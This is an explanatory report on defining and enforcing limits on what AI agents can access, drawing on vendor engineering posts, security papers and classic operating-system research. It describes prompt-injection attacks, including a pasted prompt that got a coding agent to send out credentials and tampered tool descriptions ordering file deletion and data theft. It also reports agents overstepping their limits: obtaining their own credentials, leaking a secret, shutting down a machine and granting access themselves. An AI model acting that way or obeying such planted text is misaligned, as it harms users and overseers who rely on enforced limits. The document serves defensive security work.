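# What an AI agent can reach: defining and auditing the limits of its access

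## What an agent's reach is and what it means to limit it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it take actions through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company database. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and process invoices, and these jobs require access to files, accounts, passwords or other programs. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or cause with that access, directly or through other systems that act on its output.

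One way to secure an agent is to list the resources and operations it may use, deny everything else, and enforce the limit with mechanisms outside the model. An explicit, enforced limit of this kind is a perimeter, though the term is not standard and engineers also speak of containment boundaries, capability ceilings and task envelopes. Organisations already identify, monitor and grant access to workloads, meaning running pieces of software, and this approach extends that practice to agents. Much of the recent writing comes from companies that sell agents or security products. Much of the theory comes from operating-system research of the 1970s.

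### From a model's output to an action

A language model produces only text. Software called the harness turns that text into actions, such as changing a file or sending an email. It connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on a developer's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and their descriptions, some facts about the machine, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command that lists a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message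 without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the same loop as two equations:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t) \qquad (E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p$ the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ the record of earlier actions and results, and $M_t$ the memory that persists between sessions. The action $a_t$ changes the outside world from state $E_{t-1}$ to $E_t$ and returns an observation. Because the harness samples the action from a probability distribution, no one can tell from the task alone which actions will occur. Each observation feeds into the next step. In Siu and colleagues' example, a cooking assistant looks up recipes and orders ingredients, and text on a recipe blog can influence what it orders.

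When an agent calls a local command, the harness starts a process, and the operating system checks what the process tries to open against the permissions of that process's account. When an agent calls a remote service, the harness or a separate tool server sends a request over the network, and the service checks the credential sent with it, such as a password, key or token. Many remote tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a harness discovers and calls tool servers. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and neighbouring fields, adds an optional policy check that may stop the call before the harness dispatches it.

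An agent's credentials may sit in the user's files, where any process under the same account can read them, or a tool server may hold its own key. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, favours a third arrangement, in which a trusted service outside the agent issues short-lived tokens, each for a specific resource and action, and keeps their use out of the text that the model sees. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article of May 2026, gives the reason: a secret that never enters the agent's sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the user, the model or an attacker is at fault. Anyone who holds a token can still use it for whatever it permits. OpenAI warns that a token already issued to another service may remain valid after a task ends, so access has to be revoked separately.

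Isolation comes from a layer such as an operating-system sandbox, a virtual machine or a network boundary, not from any of this machinery. OpenAI states that a harness does not inherently provide such a layer. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox, for example, covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, while tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. The model can therefore call two tools from the same list in the same way, even though the barriers between each tool and the machine are different. The prompt describes the sandbox to the model but does not enforce its limits.

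### Ambient authority

When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, it runs under the developer's account and has the same access as any other program run that way. *What are Capability-Based Systems?* (2016), a university explainer, uses the standard term for this, ambient authority, and explains that a typical UNIX process can use all of its user's files and the network, whether or not it needs them.

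Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), trace this arrangement to the way most systems record permissions. Each file carries a list of who may use it, and the list is hard to keep current if it names subjects that appear and vanish all the time, as running programs do. So the lists name user accounts, which administrators can count and reason about, and every process acts with the rights of its account. An administrator can create a separate account for one program, but Miller and colleagues point out that this still does not separate the program's running instances. An agent fixing a bug and a second copy sorting email would have identical rights.

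This weakness is tolerable in conventional software. A text editor has permission to read its user's cloud keys, but its developers did not program it to do so. An agent's actions are not fixed in advance in this way. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. Company policy may allow both the vendor and the amount, but signing a new contract is not part of processing invoices. A conventional program would have stopped at a case outside its rules, and an employee would probably have asked a manager.

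Ambient authority makes such departures more damaging. Chen and colleagues write that an agent running under a user or service account inherits more access than any single task requires, so one misled tool call can reach unrelated files, credentials and services. *AgentBound*, a research paper on confining agents' tools, describes the same problem with access inherited from the host process. Users may not notice how much access they have given an agent. The usual example is OpenClaw, a widely used agent that takes add-ons called skills. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune (2026) that misconfigured permissions can give it more authority than people realise. The harm does not require malicious software. TechRadar, reporting Microsoft's advice against running OpenClaw on an ordinary workstation, noted that normal calls made with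 legitimate permissions can expose credentials or leak data.

An agent inherits the user's access only by default, though, and a vendor can narrow it. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, the standard sandbox mode keeps network access off unless the user turns it on, and Codex needs the user's approval to edit files outside the working folder. The commands that the agent runs therefore start without these two rights, even though the developer's account has both.

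### What an agent can affect

Chen and colleagues sort the resources an agent can reach into nine "capability surfaces", and they think designers should explicitly limit, check and log each one.

| Surface | What access to it allows |
|---|---|
| Filesystem | Reading and writing local files and folders |
| Shell and processes | Running commands and starting programs |
| Network | Opening outbound connections and calling remote services |
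| Browser | Using logged-in sessions, cookies and other web state |
| Credentials | Using local secrets, tokens and keys |
| Cloud | Changing rented infrastructure through the provider's interfaces |
| Code repositories and CI/CD | Changing source code and the automated pipelines that test and release it |
| Memory stores | Reading and writing material that the agent retrieves later |
| Physical actuators | Causing effects in the physical world |

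An agent rarely uses only one of these kinds of resource. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that writes files, runs commands, opens a repository and starts a release pipeline in a single workflow. A shell gives an agent access to most of the other resources in the table, because a command can read a key and then use it. OpenAI therefore advises security teams to review tools in combination as well as individually. Access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages outside are each a risk, and together they allow an agent to disclose the data. A shell with unrestricted egress, meaning outbound traffic to any destination, can bypass controls placed higher up.

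An agent can cause some effects through other systems. For example, an agent with no access to a company's live servers may still write code that a release pipeline later installs on them. This is why security researchers distinguish permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can cause through others. Memory stores also extend an agent's reach over time, because text it saves today can influence its actions next week.

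### Reach and blast radius

A security team can't judge the risk of a deployment from a long list of surfaces alone. OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make another independent decision.

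OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it may read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company. If a person must approve every message before it goes out, the maximum completed effect along the email path is an unsent draft. But the agent has already read the sensitive records by then, and the approval does not stop them from leaving by another permitted path. If such a path exists, the blast radius is larger, and a team that looked only at the approval step would miss this.

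The reachable surface is the only one of the three measures that a team could hope to compile from configuration files. Estimating the blast radius requires judging which controls will hold, and OpenAI offers questions to guide that judgement but no formula. (Anthropic uses "blast radius" more loosely, for the damage a failure could do, and says that in theory this only grows as models gain skill and access.) The maximum completed effect depends on whether the next decision is really independent. In Anthropic's usage data, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the prompts multiplied. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But if reviewers stop reading the prompts, their approval is hardly an independent check, and counting only what the agent can do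 before that approval may understate what it can do on its own.

### The perimeter as a conditional claim

A perimeter makes a stronger kind of promise than any of these measures. Let $P$ be a set of pairs, each consisting of a resource and an operation, such as (project folder, write) or (ticket database, search). Let $A$ stand for the assumptions about the isolation layers: that the operating system blocks the calls it should block, that all outbound traffic passes through the filter, and so on. For any run $r$ of the agent, let $T(r)$ be the set of pairs that the run actually uses. The claim is then

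$$A \Rightarrow \forall r:\ T(r) \subseteq P.$$

If the isolation layers work as assumed, the agent cannot access anything outside $P$, whatever the model outputs. This holds even if the model misreads its instructions or an attacker takes complete control of its behaviour.

A claim about how the model usually behaves instead bounds a probability, $\Pr[T(r) \not\subseteq P] \leq \varepsilon$, over some collection of tasks and attacks. Anthropic draws much the same distinction between the environment, which is meant to set a hard boundary, and training, system prompts and classifiers, which shape only what the agent tends to do. Its own figures show how much $\varepsilon$ can vary. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single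 attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. A Claude Code feature that automates approvals catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. These results apply to particular models on particular tests, so a new model or a more inventive attacker would require new measurements.

The conditional claim needs no new measurement when the model changes, provided that $A$ still holds. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes around a restriction, so a stronger model may expose a false assumption that weaker ones never tested. The claim also covers only what lies outside $P$. If $P$ includes sending email to customers, it includes sending them harmful email. Siu and colleagues argue that deleting a given file may be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what task it serves,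 and that a fixed set of resources and operations cannot record either.

Denying everything outside $P$, instead of listing what is forbidden, follows a rule that Saltzer and Schroeder defend in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argue that if a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake tends to block legitimate work, and someone soon complains. If it lists exclusions, a mistake tends to allow access that should be denied, and in normal use nobody may ever notice. They also explain why testing alone cannot establish a claim like the one above. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving it means showing that the designers have anticipated every possible threat. A gap can remain after a thousand clean runs, so confidence has to come from examining the mechanism that enforces the limit.

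### The reference monitor and least privilege

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, gives the classic account of such a mechanism. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. The study assumed that one of them might be hostile. Operating systems of the day had 100,000 instructions or more, and much of this code had unrestricted access to memory. Anderson judged it virtually impossible to validate all of it. The study instead proposed concentrating the checking in one component, the reference monitor, which compares every access that a running program attempts with the accesses authorised for that program, including whether it may only read or also write. Anderson set three conditions: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, operate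 on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test.

All three requirements carry over to agents. An agent that can edit the file holding its own permissions violates the first. The Codex sandbox, as Bolin describes it, can meet the second for shell commands but not for MCP tools, which do not pass through it. The third concerns the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The assumptions in $A$ are about these components. A language model is a poor fit for the trusted computing base because nobody can yet analyse one well enough to show that it is correct. A second model that reviews the first one's actions is not a reference monitor, though it may well be useful. OpenAI classes such reviews as advisory and says they should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

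The monitor in Anderson's 1972 design checks each program against the authority of the user it runs for. An agent running under its user's account could therefore read every file the user owns and pass every check, even with the monitor working perfectly. Someone still has to choose a sensible limit for the monitor to enforce.

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule for choosing is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Their principle of complete mediation restates Anderson's second condition, that the system must check every access to every object. They also warn that if a system remembers the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result when the authority changes.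 A token that stays valid after its task has ended is a modern case of failing to do this.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, because it requires someone to know what the job needs. Chen and colleagues stress that an agent's effective behaviour is determined only at runtime, by the model's outputs, retrieved content, tool results and an often vague request. An agent with too little access can't finish its task, but granting enough for every contingency recreates ambient authority. OpenAI's compromise is to grant narrow, temporary access and to pause for a new decision when a legitimate task outgrows its scope. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules, with each violation a sign of potential trouble that deserves a careful look.

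### Two meanings of "capability"

One way to grant narrow access is with a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. Miller and colleagues emphasise that a capability both identifies a resource and authorises access to it. A filename only identifies the resource, and the system then looks up the account's rights separately, which introduces ambient authority. Chen and colleagues recommend checking each tool call against a capability token with a fixed scope and lifetime, rather than against the user's general rights.

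AI developers also use "capability" for what a model is skilled enough to do. Anthropic uses both senses in one article, where it calls model capability an important factor in risk and later describes an entry on a list of approved network destinations as a capability grant. It is clearer to call the skill an ability and keep "capability" for the grant, a right to perform a specific operation on a specific resource. The two can change independently. A perimeter withholds capabilities without changing abilities, so a stronger model inside an old perimeter has the same grants but may be able to do much more with them.

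People who agree on these concepts still disagree about where the limit belongs. Some engineers build it into the agent's environment, others would authorise each action only if it fits the task, and others start from the agent's permissions and compute what it could reach with them. A fourth view is that limiting an agent's resources is never enough, because permitted operations can do harm. Which view is strongest depends largely on three disputed questions: whether declared limits match what agents can really do, what those limits require of the isolation layers beneath them, and whether an organisation can audit an agent as it audits any other workload.

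## The case for fixing the limits in the agent's environment

Engineers who put the limit in an agent's environment assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing. They treat it as untrusted software, decide what it may access before it starts, and leave enforcement to the operating system and the network. In May 2026, Anthropic argued for containing the agent first and then trying to improve its behaviour. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft reached much the same view in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), after a year of running an agent on live cloud systems. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, described the controls such an environment needs in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026).

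All three companies sell agents or the tools to run them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) provides some outside support. It lists least privilege among its principles for agents and recommends that cloud platforms provide isolated environments with restricted file and network access. But under the same principle, an agent's scope should change as its task evolves, and a limit fixed in advance can't provide that flexibility alone.

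### Treating the agent as untrusted software

Anthropic sorts the ways an agent can go wrong into three groups. A user may ask for something harmful, the model may do something nobody asked for, or an attacker may plant instructions in what the model reads. An enforced perimeter limits what the agent can reach without having to recognise any of these, whereas a classifier has to recognise each one, and a harmful request can look ordinary.

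An exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026 shows why limits in the agent's environment matter. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, and the employee ran it. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and the model completed the theft in 24. The company's model-level defences check whether an action fits what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user.

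The 96% figure comes from one prompt, so it is not a general success rate. Anthropic's conclusion does not depend on a general rate. If the agent had been unable to read the credentials or unable to reach the outside address, the prompt should have failed even if the model tried to follow it.

The Red Team's later tests support the same conclusion. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* covers six months of attacks on agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The testers routinely got past defences that consisted of instructions to the model or a second model judging the first. Network limits slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable. But network limits alone did not protect secrets the agent could read, because the testers could often persuade it to reveal them in the chat.

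NVIDIA recommends that the operating system, rather than the harness, enforce the limits. A harness can inspect a command before it runs, but cannot control other programs that the command then starts. Operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it began.

### A perimeter for one task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that turns text into structured data. The agent has to read the code, reproduce the failure, edit a few files, run the tests and push the result to a branch where a colleague can review it. A perimeter for this job might look like this.

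```yaml
task: fix the date bug in the parser project
read:
  - /work/parser              # the project
  - /usr                      # compilers and other programs
  - /lib                      # shared libraries
write:
  - /work/parser
  - /tmp                      # temporary files
never_write:
  - /work/parser/.git/hooks   # commands that git runs by itself
  - /work/parser/.git/config
  - /work/parser/.agent       # the agent's own settings
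network:
  - packages.example.com      # downloads only
  - git.example.com           # only through the credential proxy
tools: [shell, file_editor]
credentials:
  git_token:
    held_by: proxy outside the sandbox
    valid_for: push to parser, branch fix-date-bug
lifetime: 2 hours, then delete the sandbox
everything_else: deny
```

Without the manifest, the agent would have the same access as the developer. The `read` lines stop it from reading the developer's home folder, including any cloud keys, saved browser sessions and other projects. NVIDIA recommends this restriction but doesn't class it as mandatory, and products may not apply it by default. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code as of October 2026, commands in the sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless someone narrows the setting. So whoever writes the manifest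 has to include these lines deliberately.

The `write` lines stop the agent from changing anything outside the project except temporary files. NVIDIA classes this restriction as mandatory. Some files outside the project contain commands that run automatically, for example whenever the user opens a terminal. An agent that could edit these files could add commands that would later run outside the sandbox.

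The project itself contains files of this kind. Some hold the agent's own settings, and others hold commands that run outside the sandbox, so `never_write` overrides the general permission to edit the folder. A bad edit could also spread to every colleague who copies the project. NVIDIA therefore says the agent should never be able to change these files, even if the user approves the change, and that the user should edit them by hand. This is Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

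With the `network` lines in force, the agent can't send the source code to an arbitrary website or give an outsider a connection into the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network limits depend on each other. A misled agent with no network limits can send out whatever it can read, and one with no file limits may be able to alter the system, leave the sandbox and regain the network. Data can still leave through any approved destination, so the developer should delete the package site from the list if the project's dependencies are already installed.

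The `tools` line removes the browser, email and any connection to the company's ticketing or deployment systems. It does little to restrict what the agent can do on the machine, because a shell can start any program the agent can read. The file and network lines must restrict that, and they must cover the whole agent. In Claude Code, as in Codex, the sandbox applies only to shell commands, and even the agent's own file editor runs outside it. Anthropic's documentation advises anyone who wants a single boundary around everything to run the entire program inside a container or virtual machine.

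The `credentials` entry lets the agent push its fix without holding the developer's token. Anthropic built this arrangement for the web version of Claude Code. Inside the sandbox, git, the program that tracks versions of the code, uses a limited credential to identify itself to a proxy. The proxy checks each git operation, including the target branch, before attaching the real token. The agent can't copy the token or use it to push to the main branch or open another project.

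Finally, the `lifetime` line prevents one task from leaving material for the next. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes collect cached credentials, downloaded packages and code from earlier projects, which make a later break-in more useful to an attacker.

The agent can still wreck its copy of the project, write a fix that doesn't work or put something harmful in the branch. If the company's test pipeline automatically runs whatever arrives in that branch, the agent can also affect the pipeline's machines, which the manifest doesn't mention. But version control and a reviewer can deal with most of this, and the list is short enough for a developer to consider in full.

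Some limits are easier to change during a task than others. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, locks the file and process rules when the sandbox is created but allows the network rules to change while it runs. A developer could therefore let the agent consult an extra documentation site without restarting the sandbox, but could not give it access to the home folder partway through the task.

### Manifests for tool servers

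Many agents also depend on MCP servers, which often run outside the agent's sandbox. *AgentBound* proposes a separate manifest for each server and a container that enforces it. The server's developer supplies the manifest, which briefly describes the server and lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outbound connections. The paper adapts these categories from Android app permissions. When the server starts, the user narrows each entry to a particular resource, such as one folder with read-only access or a single web address, and the container gives the server only those resources. If the agent tries to add a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, the container software halts the run.

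The researchers give the example of an agent that documents code, using one server to read files and another to fetch web pages. An attacker has altered a tool description to include instructions to erase each file after reading it and send its contents to an outside site. The model may well comply, but both steps fail because the file server has read-only access to the code and the web server can contact only the documentation site.

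Thousands of existing servers have no manifest, and someone has to write them. The researchers had a language model read the code of 296 popular servers and draft a manifest for each. Outbound network access appeared in 83% of the drafts and file reading in 74%, while few servers needed access such as use of a camera or control over other processes. The researchers then sent 96 manifests to the servers' maintainers, about 74% of whom never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is based only on the few who reached a verdict. The published percentages imply that 17 accepted the draft and four rejected it.

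In a second, more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took each of them eight hours, and compared these with the generated ones entry by entry. The two sets matched on 787 of 816 entries, or about 96%. But most servers need only a few kinds of access, so many of those matches are permissions that neither version included. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. Most of the errors were omissions, which are safer than unneeded permissions when everything unlisted is denied.

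To test enforcement, the researchers ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container stopped eight, including servers that secretly switched to a different web address and servers that tried to read files outside their scope. It failed to stop five, and the result for the last one depended on which of several attacks was used. The attacks that succeeded either stayed within permitted access or manipulated only the model's text. In one, a tool description contained an instruction to redirect a cryptocurrency payment through a payment tool that the agent was allowed to call. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves and one tester approved the permissions, so the results assume a careful user. The container typically adds a few tenths of a second when a server starts and under a millisecond per operation after that.

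### Approval prompts as the alternative

Developers can have the agent ask before each risky action instead of fixing limits in its environment, but users can tire of the requests. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required approval to write, run commands or use the network. Anthropic reports that fatigue set in within weeks. It published an approval rate of roughly 93% in May, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that the rate had risen to 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read some requests carefully, but rarely the small ones.

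To find out whether people miss dangerous requests, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers who used a coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the outcome than a developer at work would. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Its auto mode, a classifier that automates approvals, blocked 89% of the same commands. Even with these caveats, 13.6% is far below any refusal rate a security team would accept.

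An operating-system sandbox reduces how often an agent has to ask for permission. Inside the sandbox, Claude Code can run commands and write to the project, and it prompts the user only when a command needs something outside. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many accidents or attacks the sandbox prevented. Having fewer prompts might also improve safety by leading users to read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence on that.

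### Three products with different limits

Anthropic's three agent products show what a vendor gives up when it limits an agent's access more tightly. The company chose a different form of isolation for each, depending on what the product has to do and how well its users can judge the agent's actions.

| Product | Isolation | What the agent's code can reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in that session only | No access to the user's folders and no lasting workspace |
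| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the developer's computer | Writes to the project, reads most of the computer, no network by default | The user has to understand shell commands to judge exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user shares with it | Slower start and more complicated software |

The container puts the user's computer at almost no risk, but Anthropic acknowledges that the container also limits what the agent can accomplish. Claude Code needs much more access to be worth using. Its users are mostly developers, and Anthropic reasons that they can tell a harmless command from a destructive one. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it again outside the sandbox, so the limit partly depends on the user's answer. An organisation can turn this option off.

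Claude Cowork is for office work, and most of its users can't be expected to read shell commands. Anthropic therefore wanted a limit that doesn't depend on their judgement, and it used a virtual machine with its own operating system and file system. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user has chosen to share, which can be read-only or protected against deletion. The user's credentials stay outside it. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

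That version was fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not even respond to the user, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them need to communicate with other programs on the computer. Anthropic thinks moving the loop weakens security only minimally, because the machine still confines the code that the agent runs. But each tool server that an administrator allows now runs as ordinary software on the user's computer, with whatever access such software has. The virtual machine's isolation also hides the agent's activity from a company's security tools, which some customers object to.

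### What Microsoft moved out of the agent's reach

Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems and can repair them, so it needs access to machines that customers depend on. Microsoft rebuilt it after four incidents, none of which involved an attacker. The agent obtained a new credential for itself when its old one expired. It sent a test image to an outside service because it had no tool for reading the image's text. It found a customer's secret and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it. It shut down a virtual machine after one of the required safety checks became unavailable, reasoning that a similar shutdown had been safe before.

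In the original design, the harness ran on the same machine as the code that the model wrote, so the agent could inspect the software that was supposed to control it. Microsoft moved the harness to a trusted environment and now runs each agent's code in its own small virtual machine. The agent can freely install packages and start programs there, but it can't reach the software that issues credentials or sets policy. A filter outside the virtual machine blocks all outbound traffic except to approved destinations. If the agent tried to send an image to an unknown service, the request would fail.

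Microsoft also removed the credentials. When a program in the virtual machine asks for one, it receives a placeholder that is useless anywhere else. When the program sends out a request containing the placeholder, a proxy checks that the placeholder matches the current tool call, destination and operation, and that it hasn't been used before. The proxy then substitutes a real, short-lived credential. This addresses the first incident but not the third, in which the secret was in data the agent had legitimately read. Microsoft is testing a filter for that case, which removes secrets from tool results before they reach the model.

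Because the agent serves whole teams, someone with few rights could also use it to do things that only an administrator may do. Microsoft now sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to the role of the person making the request, before the model starts. The agent can never widen that person's authority, though the environment may narrow it.

The unnecessary shutdown is harder to prevent this way, because the agent was allowed to shut machines down. For now, the agent can read automatically, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is building a system that would score each action by its type, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk changes proceed, but the company calls this the least settled part of its design. The new environment has therefore made the agent safer to run, but the agent still lacks much of the promised freedom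 to make changes unattended. The environment's default settings may also be looser than the design suggests. An undated page of Microsoft's documentation lists unrestricted network access as the default, describes it as suitable for short-term tests, and recommends a stricter mode for live systems.

### When the limit blocks the work

A perimeter tight enough to be safe may prevent the agent from doing its job. Anthropic's March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured, and notes that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

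*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a standard test of command-line work, first with full administrator rights and then under stricter policies. The strictest policy removed those rights, made most of the file system read-only and limited the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

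Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that loss, 5.6 of the 7.4 points, already appeared when the researchers removed administrator rights but left files and the network open. The agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. They tried to work around it and then ran out of time or produced a wrong answer.

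Most of the drop in success came from tasks that someone could have identified beforehand. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strict policy, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 solvable tasks where that solution no longer worked, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Davidovich and colleagues also used one general policy for every task and deliberately did not add the domains that particular tasks needed. A manifest written for a single task, like the one for the parser, should therefore cause fewer failures, though it takes someone's time to write. The study measured how the restrictions affected task success but did not test whether they would stop an attack.

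Supporters reply that the realistic alternative to a restricted agent is one that keeps stopping for approval, since few organisations would leave an agent with unlimited access alone with their systems. Anthropic argues that a tight perimeter allows people to relax their supervision, and it publishes a container setup for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. An agent that takes longer but needs nobody to watch it may be more useful than a faster one that asks 50 questions. This argument seems right for harms that the perimeter rules out, but it is no reason to stop reviewing what the agent does with the access it has, such as the code it pushes to a branch.

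Anthropic's defaults show how much convenience matters. According to its October documentation, the sandbox is off by default, whereas the auto mode classifier became the default for most individual and team plans in August. The classifier is more convenient because it doesn't need a list of folders and domains. But its 83% catch rate comes from only 52 real cases of overeager actions, and Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

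Users may also remove a limit they find tiresome. By June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. An organisation can stop users from loosening the sandbox by locking its settings, and NVIDIA recommends central prohibitions that no individual approval can override. It also recommends requiring a new approval each time any other exception is used, because an attacker could exploit a remembered approval. If exceptions were common, this would bring back approval fatigue. The perimeter therefore has to include what the task routinely needs, so that requests to go beyond it are rare enough for someone to read them.

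## The case for authorising each action against the task

A perimeter around a machine or an account can't block one use of an access while allowing another. Even a well-built sandbox might not have stopped OpenAI's invoice agent from renewing the document-signing subscription, because the renewal could have gone through the payment service the agent needs for invoices. The agent would then have committed the company to a new contract that nobody had decided to sign, without leaving its perimeter.

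OpenAI concludes that holding a credential does not give an agent authority for a task, and that connecting a tool does not permit every use of it. The short-lived tokens it recommends would therefore be exchanged for one that represents the whole task and is tied to the person who requested it, so the company can set the scope before granting any access.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a case from a company's own tests of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to internal systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request. The article argues that a user's "yes" should authorise one request on one resource, rather than a role.

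The parser manifest in the previous section already limited an agent to one task. Checking each action also makes it possible to examine the details of a request, such as which invoice the agent wants to pay, and to change what the agent is permitted to do as the task goes on.

### How much narrower a task is than a role

Companies usually grant access by role, so an agent in the finance department gets whatever finance staff might need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) estimates how much of that access a single task uses. The paper uses 600 invented requests to agents in six departments of a fictional company. Each request is labelled with the smallest set of permissions it requires, out of a possible 15. The riskiest permissions count three times as much as the safest.

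Compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced the weighted total by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each request and predicted the permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4%. Few companies would grant every permission to every agent, so the department limits are a fairer baseline, and the model removed 78.3% of the weighted total that remained under them. But these reductions include permissions that tasks needed, and 23% of the test tasks lost at least one needed permission.

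A single success rate for attacks on an agent does not show whether narrower grants prevent harm, since an attack may fail when the model resists it or when the service refuses the request. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) separated these causes by recording one request from a model and submitting it under different credentials. In a typical scenario, a user asks for a summary of a report, and planted text contains an instruction to delete the file.

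Five small open models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading planted text in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. About a third of these, 2,054, were requests outside the task. The service carried out 1,649 of them with a broad credential and none with a credential limited to the task's actions and resources. With the limited credential, it also refused no request that the task allowed. Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should block every request outside the task, and that the researcher, rather than an automated system, set the limits. The experiment is still useful because the models were just as compromised in both conditions, so the difference in harm came entirely from the credential.

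### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by Cloudflare in August 2026, sets out a full design for this kind of control. Its central rule is that permission for one action never carries over to the next. Software outside the model checks every action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources already accessed during the task. The design is a reference architecture with no reported trials, and Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, has an interest in it because its products could host many of the parts.

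The process begins with a template, which someone writes once for each kind of task. It might allow a reconciliation agent to read three tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, the access engine, which makes the authorisation decisions, combines the template with three other limits:

$$P_0 = P_{\text{template}} \cap P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{service}} \cap P_{\text{owner}}$$

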